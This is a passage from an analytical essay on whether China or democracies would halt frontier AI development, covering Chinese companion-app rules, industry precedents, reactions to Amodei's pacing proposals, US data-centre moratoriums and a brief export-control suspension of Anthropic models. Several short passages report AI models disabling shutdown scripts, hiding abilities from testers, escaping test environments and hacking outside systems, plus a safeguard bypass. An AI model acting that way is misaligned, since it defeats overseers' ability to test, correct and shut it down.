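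But this is a weak test. Singer and Sheehan wrote in July 2025 that technological confidence and economic growth were pointing in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. Either result in 2026 could then be explained, tighter rules by the confidence or looser ones by the weak economy. Companion apps had also become popular and were causing visible problems, which might have led to regulation at any point in the cycle.

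Regulators also loosened the companion rules before they took effect. The draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), covered all emotional interaction with a human-like AI. The final text covers only continuing emotional interaction and adds the exclusions for work, education and research. The draft also aimed to prevent "abuse and loss of control", which the final text replaced with milder language about encouraging the services to do good. Regulators had loosened a draft in the same way in 2023, when the leadership supposedly felt much weaker. Officials may therefore be trying to serve both control and growth in every regulation, with a strict first draft and a narrower final one, rather than alternating between the two goals every few years.

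### Do the rules mainly help the industry?

Zhang, a law professor, argues that Chinese AI legislation does more to help companies than to restrain them. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. In Zhang's view, the 2023 measures mostly restated existing law and gave the public little protection. They mainly signalled to investors, after the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, that the government now wanted the industry to grow. The signal was believable because the government had softened the draft, which suggested that officials who favoured development had prevailed over those who favoured control.

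Much in the 2026 rules supports this view. They commit the state to supporting Chinese algorithms and chips and encourage companies to develop companions for children and the elderly. 董 and 汪 point out that a 2025 government plan called for faster development of companion apps. In May 2026, after the companion rules were published but before they took effect, the same regulator joined two economic ministries in issuing guidelines to promote agents that carry out tasks. Officials expected these agents to be a much larger part of the industry than the small part they were restricting.

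But Zhang's claim that the rules offer little protection no longer holds. The companion rules contain specific duties towards children and people at risk of suicide, and they led three of the country's biggest technology companies to abandon a popular feature before they took effect. A government that wanted only to reassure investors would not have written them. Zhang's argument does allow for such rules, because it attributes the lenient approach partly to the social harms of AI not yet being a serious threat to stability. On that reasoning, officials would probably act if they came to see lonely, dependent teenagers as such a threat, at least where acting did little harm to the wider industry.

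Zhang also warns that lenient regulation could allow accidents or even disasters. The present rules show how Chinese officials respond to harms they have already seen in consumer products, which may be a poor guide to what they would do after a large accident or if they began to fear the models themselves.

### What the rules cost developers

The most obvious burden is a delay before release. Lawyers whom Zhang cites say that the security assessment for generative AI requires more detail and takes considerably longer than earlier assessments of online services. Apple also had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023, before the new rules took effect.

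According to Singer and Sheehan, companies registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. The rules were in force for only four and a half months of 2023, so if all 64 came in that period, the rate rose only from about 14 a month to about 20. These figures don't measure how long each service waited. Singer and Sheehan suggest that officials became more relaxed because a chatbot talks to one person at a time. A forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

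The compliance work has also grown, because the companion rules add to the earlier ones instead of replacing them. A companion app now has to register its algorithm, label its output, vet its training data, moderate conversations and submit safety assessments. This resembles the early stages of a regulatory ratchet, although regulators have so far added rules for particular products without making the general ones much harder to meet. Small companies probably suffer most, since much of this work costs about the same however many users they have. Services that cannot influence public opinion are exempt from the review, which Zhang thinks helps start-ups significantly.

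Some companies warn that rigid rules will impede innovation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). However, there is little evidence that the rules have made Chinese models less capable. In early 2025, about a year and a half after the generative AI measures took effect, DeepSeek released a model that could compete with the best American ones. MiniMax had to pull its companion app Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, yet it became one of China's leading model developers. ByteDance launched a paid version of Doubao, based on its newest models, weeks before it withdrew its AI companions.

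Even with these successes, nobody knows whether Chinese models would have been better without the rules, which could slow developers indirectly. Companies need a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from companion chats, so they may have less training data. The rules may also make investors wary. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the year to early 2025, and Singer and Sheehan name regulation as one of several causes, along with slow growth and international tension. But they say DeepSeek's next model might be late because of a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls had made hard to buy.

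The Chinese government has also restricted frontier developers directly, though not through its consumer rules. Officials reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders, and have told recruiters to stop approaching its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. These measures could make it harder for DeepSeek to raise money or work with foreign researchers, but they are meant to keep its work in China rather than to stop it.

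## Whether China would stop frontier development

China limits consumer AI even though this costs its companies money. People who expect an authoritarian state to halt AI first often cite these limits as evidence that China's leaders value control above growth. They conclude that the leaders would stop companies from training more capable models if those models threatened that control. The limits on consumer AI are not enough to support either inference.

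### From companion apps to training runs

The Chinese government has given up little growth for control so far. The companion rules led Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba to drop a popular feature, but all three kept their chatbots. The government may not be willing to give up much more growth.

Suppose that China's leaders accept any restriction for which

*w* × *k* > *c*

where *k* is the control they gain, *c* is the growth they lose, and *w* is how much growth they would give up for one unit of control. Say, with invented numbers, that the companion rules gained one unit of control and cost one unit of growth. By adopting them, the leaders showed that *w* is more than 1. If halting frontier development would gain 100 units of control and cost 10,000 units of growth, they would do it only if *w* were more than 100, and nobody can tell from the companion rules whether it is. A halt could even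 reduce their control. If China stopped and the United States went on to build much better weapons, the Communist Party would be less secure than before.

The Covid lockdowns are better evidence that China's leaders will sacrifice a lot of economic growth for control. The government kept them through most of 2022, when growth fell to about 3%. But they were also a public health measure, and the government abandoned them that December, within weeks of street protests.

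The argument also treats limits on the use of AI as evidence that China would limit training. Officials could have covered development in the 2023 rules on generative AI, but they exempted research and internal use. This is only mild evidence against their willingness to restrict development, because the rules were mainly about content, and officials worried about losing control of a model might decide differently.

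Limits on use could still affect training indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Regulators also know from the algorithm registry and the security reviews which companies to call if the leaders want a halt. This makes a halt easier to carry out without giving the leaders a reason to want one.

### Industries China has closed or held back

China's treatment of other industries is a better guide, because some of those restrictions were much more costly.

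| What China limited | Main dates | Did the state see strategic value in it? | Did the limit last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency trading and mining | Closed exchanges in 2017; banned all trading and mining in 2021 | No, it preferred its own digital currency | Yes, but illegal mining continues |
| For-profit tutoring in school subjects | July 2021 | No | Partly; enforcement has eased |
| Children's online gaming | Daily limits from 2019, much stricter from September 2021 | Some in the games industry, none in children's playing time | Yes |
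| Genetically modified (GM) food crops | Rice and maize passed safety reviews in 2009, but farmers could not grow them commercially | Yes | Until 2023 for maize and soybeans; still in place for rice |
| Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | A court jailed the researcher in 2019; a specific crime since March 2021 | Yes in gene editing, but not in this use | Yes |

The tutoring ban is the best evidence that Chinese leaders will sacrifice an industry. Companies that taught school subjects to children up to about age 15 had to become non-profit, stop teaching at weekends and stop raising money on stock markets. New Oriental, one of the largest, laid off about 60,000 people. Officials wanted to reduce the pressure on children and the expense for parents, though some families then hired private tutors in secret, often at higher prices. Tutoring largely helps pupils compete with one another for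 a limited number of university places, so the country loses little if they all have less of it, whereas a country that was alone in stopping AI development would fall behind others.

Cryptocurrency was even less useful to the state. It helped people move money abroad, and mining, which means running computers to earn new coins, used a lot of electricity. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of the world's bitcoin mining fell from 46% in April 2021 to zero in July. By September it was back to about a fifth, because miners had hidden their machines. Mining, like training AI, needs many chips and a lot of power, so its return suggests that even a determined authoritarian state could struggle to enforce a halt. A frontier training run would be harder to hide, though, because it needs thousands of chips working closely together.

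Since September 2021, China has allowed children to play online games for only one hour a day, and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. This cost the industry little, because children accounted for a very small share of its revenue. In December 2023, regulators proposed spending limits for players of all ages. Tencent and its rival NetEase together lost about $80 billion in market value. Officials then dropped the proposal, and the draft disappeared from the regulator's website in January 2024.

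GM crops are the closest parallel to AI, because the state considered them strategically important. China had grown GM cotton since 1997, but many people distrusted GM food. In a 2013 speech Xi Jinping called for bold research and caution in bringing the crops to market, and warned against leaving that market to foreign companies. In 2017 state-owned ChemChina bought the Swiss seed company Syngenta for $43 billion. Worry about relying on imported food then helped change the policy. Trial planting of maize and soybeans began in 2021, and in December 2023 the government licensed 26 companies to produce or sell the seeds. State laboratories kept developing new varieties throughout the fourteen years in which officials held them back, much as Chinese companies now train models that they are not allowed to release freely.

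The ban on gene-edited babies also restricts one use of a technology that China otherwise supports. In November 2018 the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison, but Chinese scientists still edit the genes of crops and develop gene therapies for patients. Many other countries also forbid pregnancies from edited embryos, so the ban gave China's rivals no advantage. The ban suggests that China can keep a restriction for a long time when its competitors observe the same one.

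China did not stop research in a field it considered strategic in any of these five cases. The closest it has come is probably its long pause on inland reactors, which still allowed construction on the coast. China clearly considers AI strategic. Its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI "must be treated as a strategic industry" (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*).

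### How China answered the American proposals

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower frontier development, and the heads of rival companies soon backed the call. The Chinese government replied two days later. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

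Both ministries attacked the motives behind the proposal, but neither is reported to have ruled out slowing down on other terms. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia, quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. Su explained that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and has spent years catching up. If Su is right, better terms would remove only part of China's objection.

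Experts in Chinese state media were more openly suspicious. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Qi that American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because they were finding it harder to stay ahead, and predicted that no company would slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said that they slowed some of their work, so Ma was at least partly wrong. But the delays they announced are short and unlikely to convince anyone who thinks the Americans are trying to protect a lead.

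Chinese advisers were still opposed after those announcements. Gao Wen directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, he said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI because of one worry or another (Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*).

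Gao's objection is stronger evidence of unwillingness than the September statements because it did not depend on who proposed the slowdown or what else they asked for. It would apply equally to a proposal from inside China. However, Gao advises the government but does not decide its policy and, as the head of an AI laboratory, has an interest in continued funding.

*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao would, however, accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Systems that improve themselves without human help, which worry Amodei most, might well fit this description. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits they had set. Regulators who waited to identify such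 a model might therefore act too late. To act in time, they would have to restrict training more broadly, which Gao opposes.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the same forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI. He suggested civil aviation as a model because it combines strict safety rules with innovation. Aviation regulators sometimes ground an aircraft type entirely. In March 2019 China was the first country to ground Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, and Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023. This was easier because the aircraft was foreign, but a government that followed aviation's approach could suspend one AI model without halting the industry.

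### A slowdown tied to chips

In his September essay, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. Stan reports that he called for action against smuggling and China's remote use of data centres abroad. One of his stated goals was to keep the lead of democracies over autocracies "as large as possible". Even a Chinese government that badly wanted AI to slow down would have had good reason to reject these proposals.

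Suppose that a slowdown by both countries is worth *S* to China, and that its loss from tighter chip controls would be *L*. China will refuse a deal that combines the two whenever *S* is less than *L*. It would therefore refuse whether it saw no benefit in slowing down or a large benefit that was still smaller than the loss from the chip controls. Only an offer without the chip controls could show whether *S* is above zero.

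No one who could speak for the United States had made such an offer. Amodei runs a company and cannot commit the American government. On 26 September, just after a three-day summit with Xi in Washington, President Trump said the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) quotes Trump's reason for not cooperating with China on AI: "we're leading by a lot". If China had agreed to slow down that week, it would have done so alone.

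Some analysts see existing chip controls as a slowdown that the United States imposes on China alone, according to The News International. Chinese officials who agree may think the United States should make the next concession.

None of this shows that China would accept a better offer. If its leaders wanted a slowdown without the chip controls, they could have proposed one, but they do not appear to have done so publicly. They may have expected Trump to refuse, or feared that a pause would preserve the American lead. Even so, the apparent lack of a public proposal is weak evidence that they do not much want a slowdown.

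### What worries Chinese officials

Official concern about AI has nevertheless grown. In September 2024, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China published a framework of AI risks. The committee could not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added that such a system might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

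TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September, the day the ministries rejected Amodei's proposal. The framework treats part of this danger as already present. It finds that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether people will be able to foresee and control where this leads. It also describes models that disabled their own shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

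The framework includes safety guidelines for researching and developing models, so it applies at an earlier stage than the consumer rules. But it is guidance, not law, as Martin (2026) notes in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. The committee also calls promoting innovation the "first task" and recommends a tolerant attitude to research. It lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety because they could cut off supplies of chips and software.

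Chen's essay, published the day before, reveals more about what the security services fear. Chen listed six risks, starting with the danger to China's "political security, institutional security, and ideological security". The others were cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, foreign technology controls, the use of algorithms in governing society, and the effects of AI on war. In Martin's summary, none of the six is a model escaping human control. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, takes the essay to show that the Party worries mainly about keeping political control. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

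These fears mostly concern foreign models and people who use AI against the Party, so they support the idea that the Party would stop AI to keep control less than they seem to. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of how much more dangerous hacking had become. Stopping Chinese developers would do nothing about American models and would leave China with weaker defences against them. Chen's proposals fit this reading. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that they include a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews and more research into Chinese chips and software.

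Chen also called for laws that cover AI research and development as well as its use. Such laws could be used to halt training, although Chen did not suggest this. The fear of foreign hacking could also change how officials see their own models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI ‘warning shots’ focus Beijing on national security risks* reports that Chinese policymakers used to concentrate on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but that the hacking ability of the best models has changed how they see AI's dangers. The problem now extends to Chinese models. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

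Some Chinese scientists speak openly about the risk of human extinction from AI. Zeng Yi, who directs an AI safety institute in Beijing, told the World Peace Forum there in July 2026 that AI could replace people and cause their extinction, and that nobody should forget the responsibility to control it (reported by the Chinese news site Guancha, 2026). The government evidently allows this discussion at a prominent event in the capital, which makes a later change of policy easier to imagine.

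In mid-November the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. The article does not call for slowing down. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) covers the range of reactions to it. Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which sounds less alarming.

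Chinese AI companies do not behave as if they expect a halt. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. If these companies expected the government to ban such work soon, they would probably be more discreet about it. jacquesthibs also suggests that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet AI far beyond it. Officials who think the same way would see great benefits in continuing and only moderate dangers.

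### The November talks

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the agency's Russian-language account, Xi also said that the two countries should increase contact and coordination, prevent the risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xi had used almost the same words about human control at a conference in Shanghai in July.

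Trump described the outcome in stronger terms the next day, saying the two leaders "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. That would extend an understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could keep such a promise without slowing the training of new models.

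Trump's tone had changed since September. This matters because China can hardly show whether it would join a mutual slowdown until the United States is willing to discuss one. But neither government has explained what the guardrails would be, and jacquesthibs found little more detail in the Chinese foreign ministry's published record. The disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

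Earlier agreements have been slow to produce results. In September the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session due in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). They also announced a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that by early December the status of both was unclear, and that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. Gong said the two countries still had to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones to report.

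### What would show willingness

The best evidence that China would stop frontier development would be a rule that made Chinese developers train a less capable model than they otherwise could, or train it later. For example, the government might require permission for training runs above a certain size and then refuse it to a leading company. The comprehensive AI law that Beijing said in May it was speeding up would be an obvious place for such a requirement. To count as a halt, the rule would also have to cover state and military laboratories. More warnings from Chinese officials would be weak evidence, because warnings don't restrict developers and officials have issued many while the industry grew.

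If Chinese officials stopped a model because it gave forbidden answers about Taiwan, they would be enforcing the existing content rules at an earlier stage. To halt frontier development, they would have to stop a model because of what it could do, even if its answers followed those rules and only its developer would use it. Outsiders might find such a decision hard to confirm, since the government could give the order in secret and a shortage of chips could cause the same delay.

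China could also show willingness through diplomacy, by offering to slow down if the United States did the same and by letting foreign inspectors into its data centres. An offer without inspections would be much weaker evidence, because China could make it for publicity while expecting the United States to refuse.

An accident could change the leaders' minds quickly. Su thinks China's central control over infrastructure and business may help it respond to an AI disaster better than the United States, though Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment warns that neither government seems ready for a real loss of control. Without an accident, the earliest test may be Zhipu's plan for a self-training model, which could come close to the kind that Gao would allow regulators to restrict. If regulators let Zhipu train it without asking for any safeguards, Gao's exception probably has little influence on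 policy. If they stopped the company before it had anything to release, that would be the first direct sign that China is willing to hold back its own frontier development.

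## What democracies have done to slow AI

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said so (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), 8% said it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from the same month in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

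People who think AI is developing too fast don't necessarily want to stop it. In the September survey, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown, that it might give China an advantage, seems to matter less to voters than to him.

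Ipsos surveyed people in 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* and found that Europeans and North Americans were more nervous about AI, while people in Asia and Latin America were more excited. Most Latin American countries and several Asian ones are democracies, so living in a democracy does not by itself make people want AI to slow down. Pressure for a slowdown is likely to be strongest in rich Western democracies, including the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies.

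### From opinion to law

Congress has passed no law that limits how capable a model a company may train. One reason may be that neither party has an advantage on the issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust neither. Two-thirds disapprove of Trump's handling of it, but many of them apparently don't think the Democrats would do better. In Kolb's account of social movements, politicians change position when they risk losing their seats, but a voter who distrusts both parties on AI is unlikely to switch parties over it.

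U.S. states have done more, but little that would slow AI development. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and forbidden them to release any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It does not restrict which models a company may train. New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

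The federal government has tried to stop states from going further. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Senate vote suggests that Congress would be reluctant to override state laws without replacing them with federal rules.

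### Models taken out of service

Governments have moved much faster when they could use powers they already had. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The regulator said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train ChatGPT, and that the service did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after explaining more clearly how it used personal data, giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training, and asking Italian users to confirm their age.

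The complaint about training data could have led to a de facto ban if the regulator had insisted on consent, because no company could get consent from everyone named in the billions of pages used to train a language model. The Italian authority accepted a right to object instead. China made a similar retreat that summer, when it dropped its demand that chatbots always be accurate. The Italian authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company contested, but ChatGPT stayed available.

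The American government acted more abruptly against Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, it ordered the company to suspend all access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order was an export control, which governments normally use to keep weapons and sensitive technology out of foreign hands. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company disabled both models for every customer because it could not otherwise comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed in service.

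The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and several outside groups had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. This account comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to understate the danger.

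The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports. The suspension had lasted eighteen days.

An American administration took two of the world's most capable models away from all their users within hours, without a vote, a hearing or a published reason, and reversed the decision just as easily. This complicates the usual contrast between slow democracies and authoritarian states that can act by order. The order restricted access to finished models, including access by Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not forbid the company to train anything.

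### Data centres

Opposition to AI has had the most effect on data centre construction. Bernard's *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026) counts almost 400 new bills about data centres in state legislatures and Congress in the year to August 2026. The share of bills offering developers new or larger incentives, such as tax breaks, fell from about 32% in the previous few years to 11% in the 2026 sessions, and some of the 2026 incentives rewarded companies for reducing the harm their sites do. Bernard tracks the bills for an environmental justice group that opposes many data centre projects, but the count is easy to check.

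New York has gone furthest. On 4 June its legislature approved a one-year halt to permits for large new data centres, along with measures to protect households, as French (2026) reports in *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*. In July the governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the country's first statewide moratorium by executive order, pausing new "hyperscale" data centres, the largest kind. The legislation behind it would also require large data centres to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030, and might affect some existing ones, according to Burns's *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* (2026).

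Lawmakers first set that legislation aside while the moratorium was in effect. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that by early December a bill with stringent rules was on its way to Hochul, and many upstate residents and environmental groups wanted her to sign it. The bill's supporters had asked for a temporary halt, but they consider this one too weak.

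Other states are at earlier stages:

| Place | What has happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | The governor paused new hyperscale data centres in July 2026 | In force; stricter bill awaiting the governor |
| A county in Maryland | Officials adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026 | Adopted |
| Virginia | Lawmakers proposed moratoriums in October 2026 | Proposed |
| New Mexico | Lawmakers are preparing a moratorium bill for the 2027 session | Planned |
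| Washington State | The governor backed tighter rules in December 2026, while campaigners wanted a moratorium | Under discussion |
| United States | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium in March 2026 | Not law |

Virginia is the most important of the states that have yet to decide on a moratorium, because it has the largest concentration of data centres in the world. Lawmakers there have proposed moratoriums on new data centres (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). New Mexico lawmakers plan to introduce a moratorium bill in the 2027 session, and state representative Micaela Lara Cadena has been explaining the reasons for it (Davis, *State lawmakers plan data center moratorium bill for 2027 legislative session*, 2026). Campaigners in Washington State want a moratorium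 to protect vulnerable communities (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

These motives are mostly local. Bernard describes a mixture of worry about the environment and quality of life near the sites and a wider backlash against AI. A developer may satisfy people who object to noise or higher electricity bills by paying for its own power station or building elsewhere, but that would not satisfy people who fear the models themselves. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argue that governments still have to hold the companies accountable. A moratorium on new data centers does not regulate the models running in existing ones.

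The effect on frontier development depends on how easily companies can build elsewhere. If the states with a moratorium would have hosted a share *s* of the country's new capacity, and developers can move a share *m* of that to other states, the country loses

*s* × (1 − *m*)

of what it would have built. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states due to host a tenth of new capacity impose a pause and developers move four-fifths of it. The country then loses only 2%. If the pauses spread to states due to host 60%, suitable sites elsewhere would become scarce, and developers might be able to move only half. The loss would then be 30%. So one state's moratorium can be nearly harmless to the industry while a dozen could hurt it badly, and by December 2026 only one state had acted.

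### Washington and Brussels resist

The national government shows little interest in joining the states. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected a moratorium on AI. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, said it was up to developers to make the technology safe and that the alarm was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

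The White House had seemed to be considering something firmer in the spring. In May the *New York Times* reported that the administration might set up a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, called this a recognition that big technology companies cannot regulate themselves (*White House working group on AI*, Hardin 2026). But on 29 September Trump announced an agreement that relies on the companies to regulate themselves.

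OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and self-policing. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start".

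On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, board oversight and audits will help only when someone can make executives act on the findings. The accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, and the White House was weighing whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Even binding audits would not slow training unless a bad result had consequences.

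The European Union has a much more detailed law, the AI Act of 2024, but has postponed a large part of it. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them, after companies complained that they could not comply in time and some politicians worried that Europe was falling behind. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to a delay. Most of the rules are now due in December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery are due in August 2028.

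The delay did not cover the Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, the part that comes closest to frontier development. Companies that offer these models in Europe must assess and reduce the serious risks they pose. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply and, as a last resort, make them withdraw a model from the European market. Europe therefore has a legal way to stop a release, but an American company could keep training the model and sell it everywhere else.

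### Proposals from inside the industry

The most far-reaching plans to slow AI in 2026 came from the people building it. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worried about AI that does the research needed to build better AI. They wanted governments to be able to slow this process, but did not ask for an immediate halt.

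Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he added. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, but China's government rejected it.

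The second essay, in November, outlined a law based on the idea. Amodei lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators placed inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", and the pacing of frontier development. Recursive self-improvement means that each AI system builds a better successor, with people contributing less and less. Under the proposals, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

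The wait would slow a company noticeably without stopping it. Suppose a developer produces a much stronger model every six months and can make no progress on the next one while it waits. A wait of 60 to 90 days would stretch each cycle to eight or nine months, cutting the pace of progress to between two-thirds and three-quarters of its former speed. In practice the loss would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working. A company would have to go through at least forty 90-day waits to reach the ten-year delay in Matthew Barnett's definition of an indefinite halt.

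The power to block training has no such limit. How much training an agency could block would depend on the legal standard and on who applied it. An agency that had to show a specific danger could block a few training runs, while one that could wait for proof of safety might block them all. This is the only proposal from leading companies so far that could turn into an indefinite halt, although Amodei opposes such a halt.

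Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He fought the 2025 attempt to override state laws, and says that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from being sued for negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees strongly on both points but doubts that Anthropic's approach is cautious enough. Anthropic argues that it can pull its rivals towards safer practices by being one of the leaders. Mowshowitz considers the standard it sets "still woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think spreading it is worth speeding up the race.

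This plan is somewhat at odds with how slowly legislatures work. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. A law that took Congress two years to pass would come several model generations too late to control the pace of the models that worry him now.

### The charge of regulatory capture

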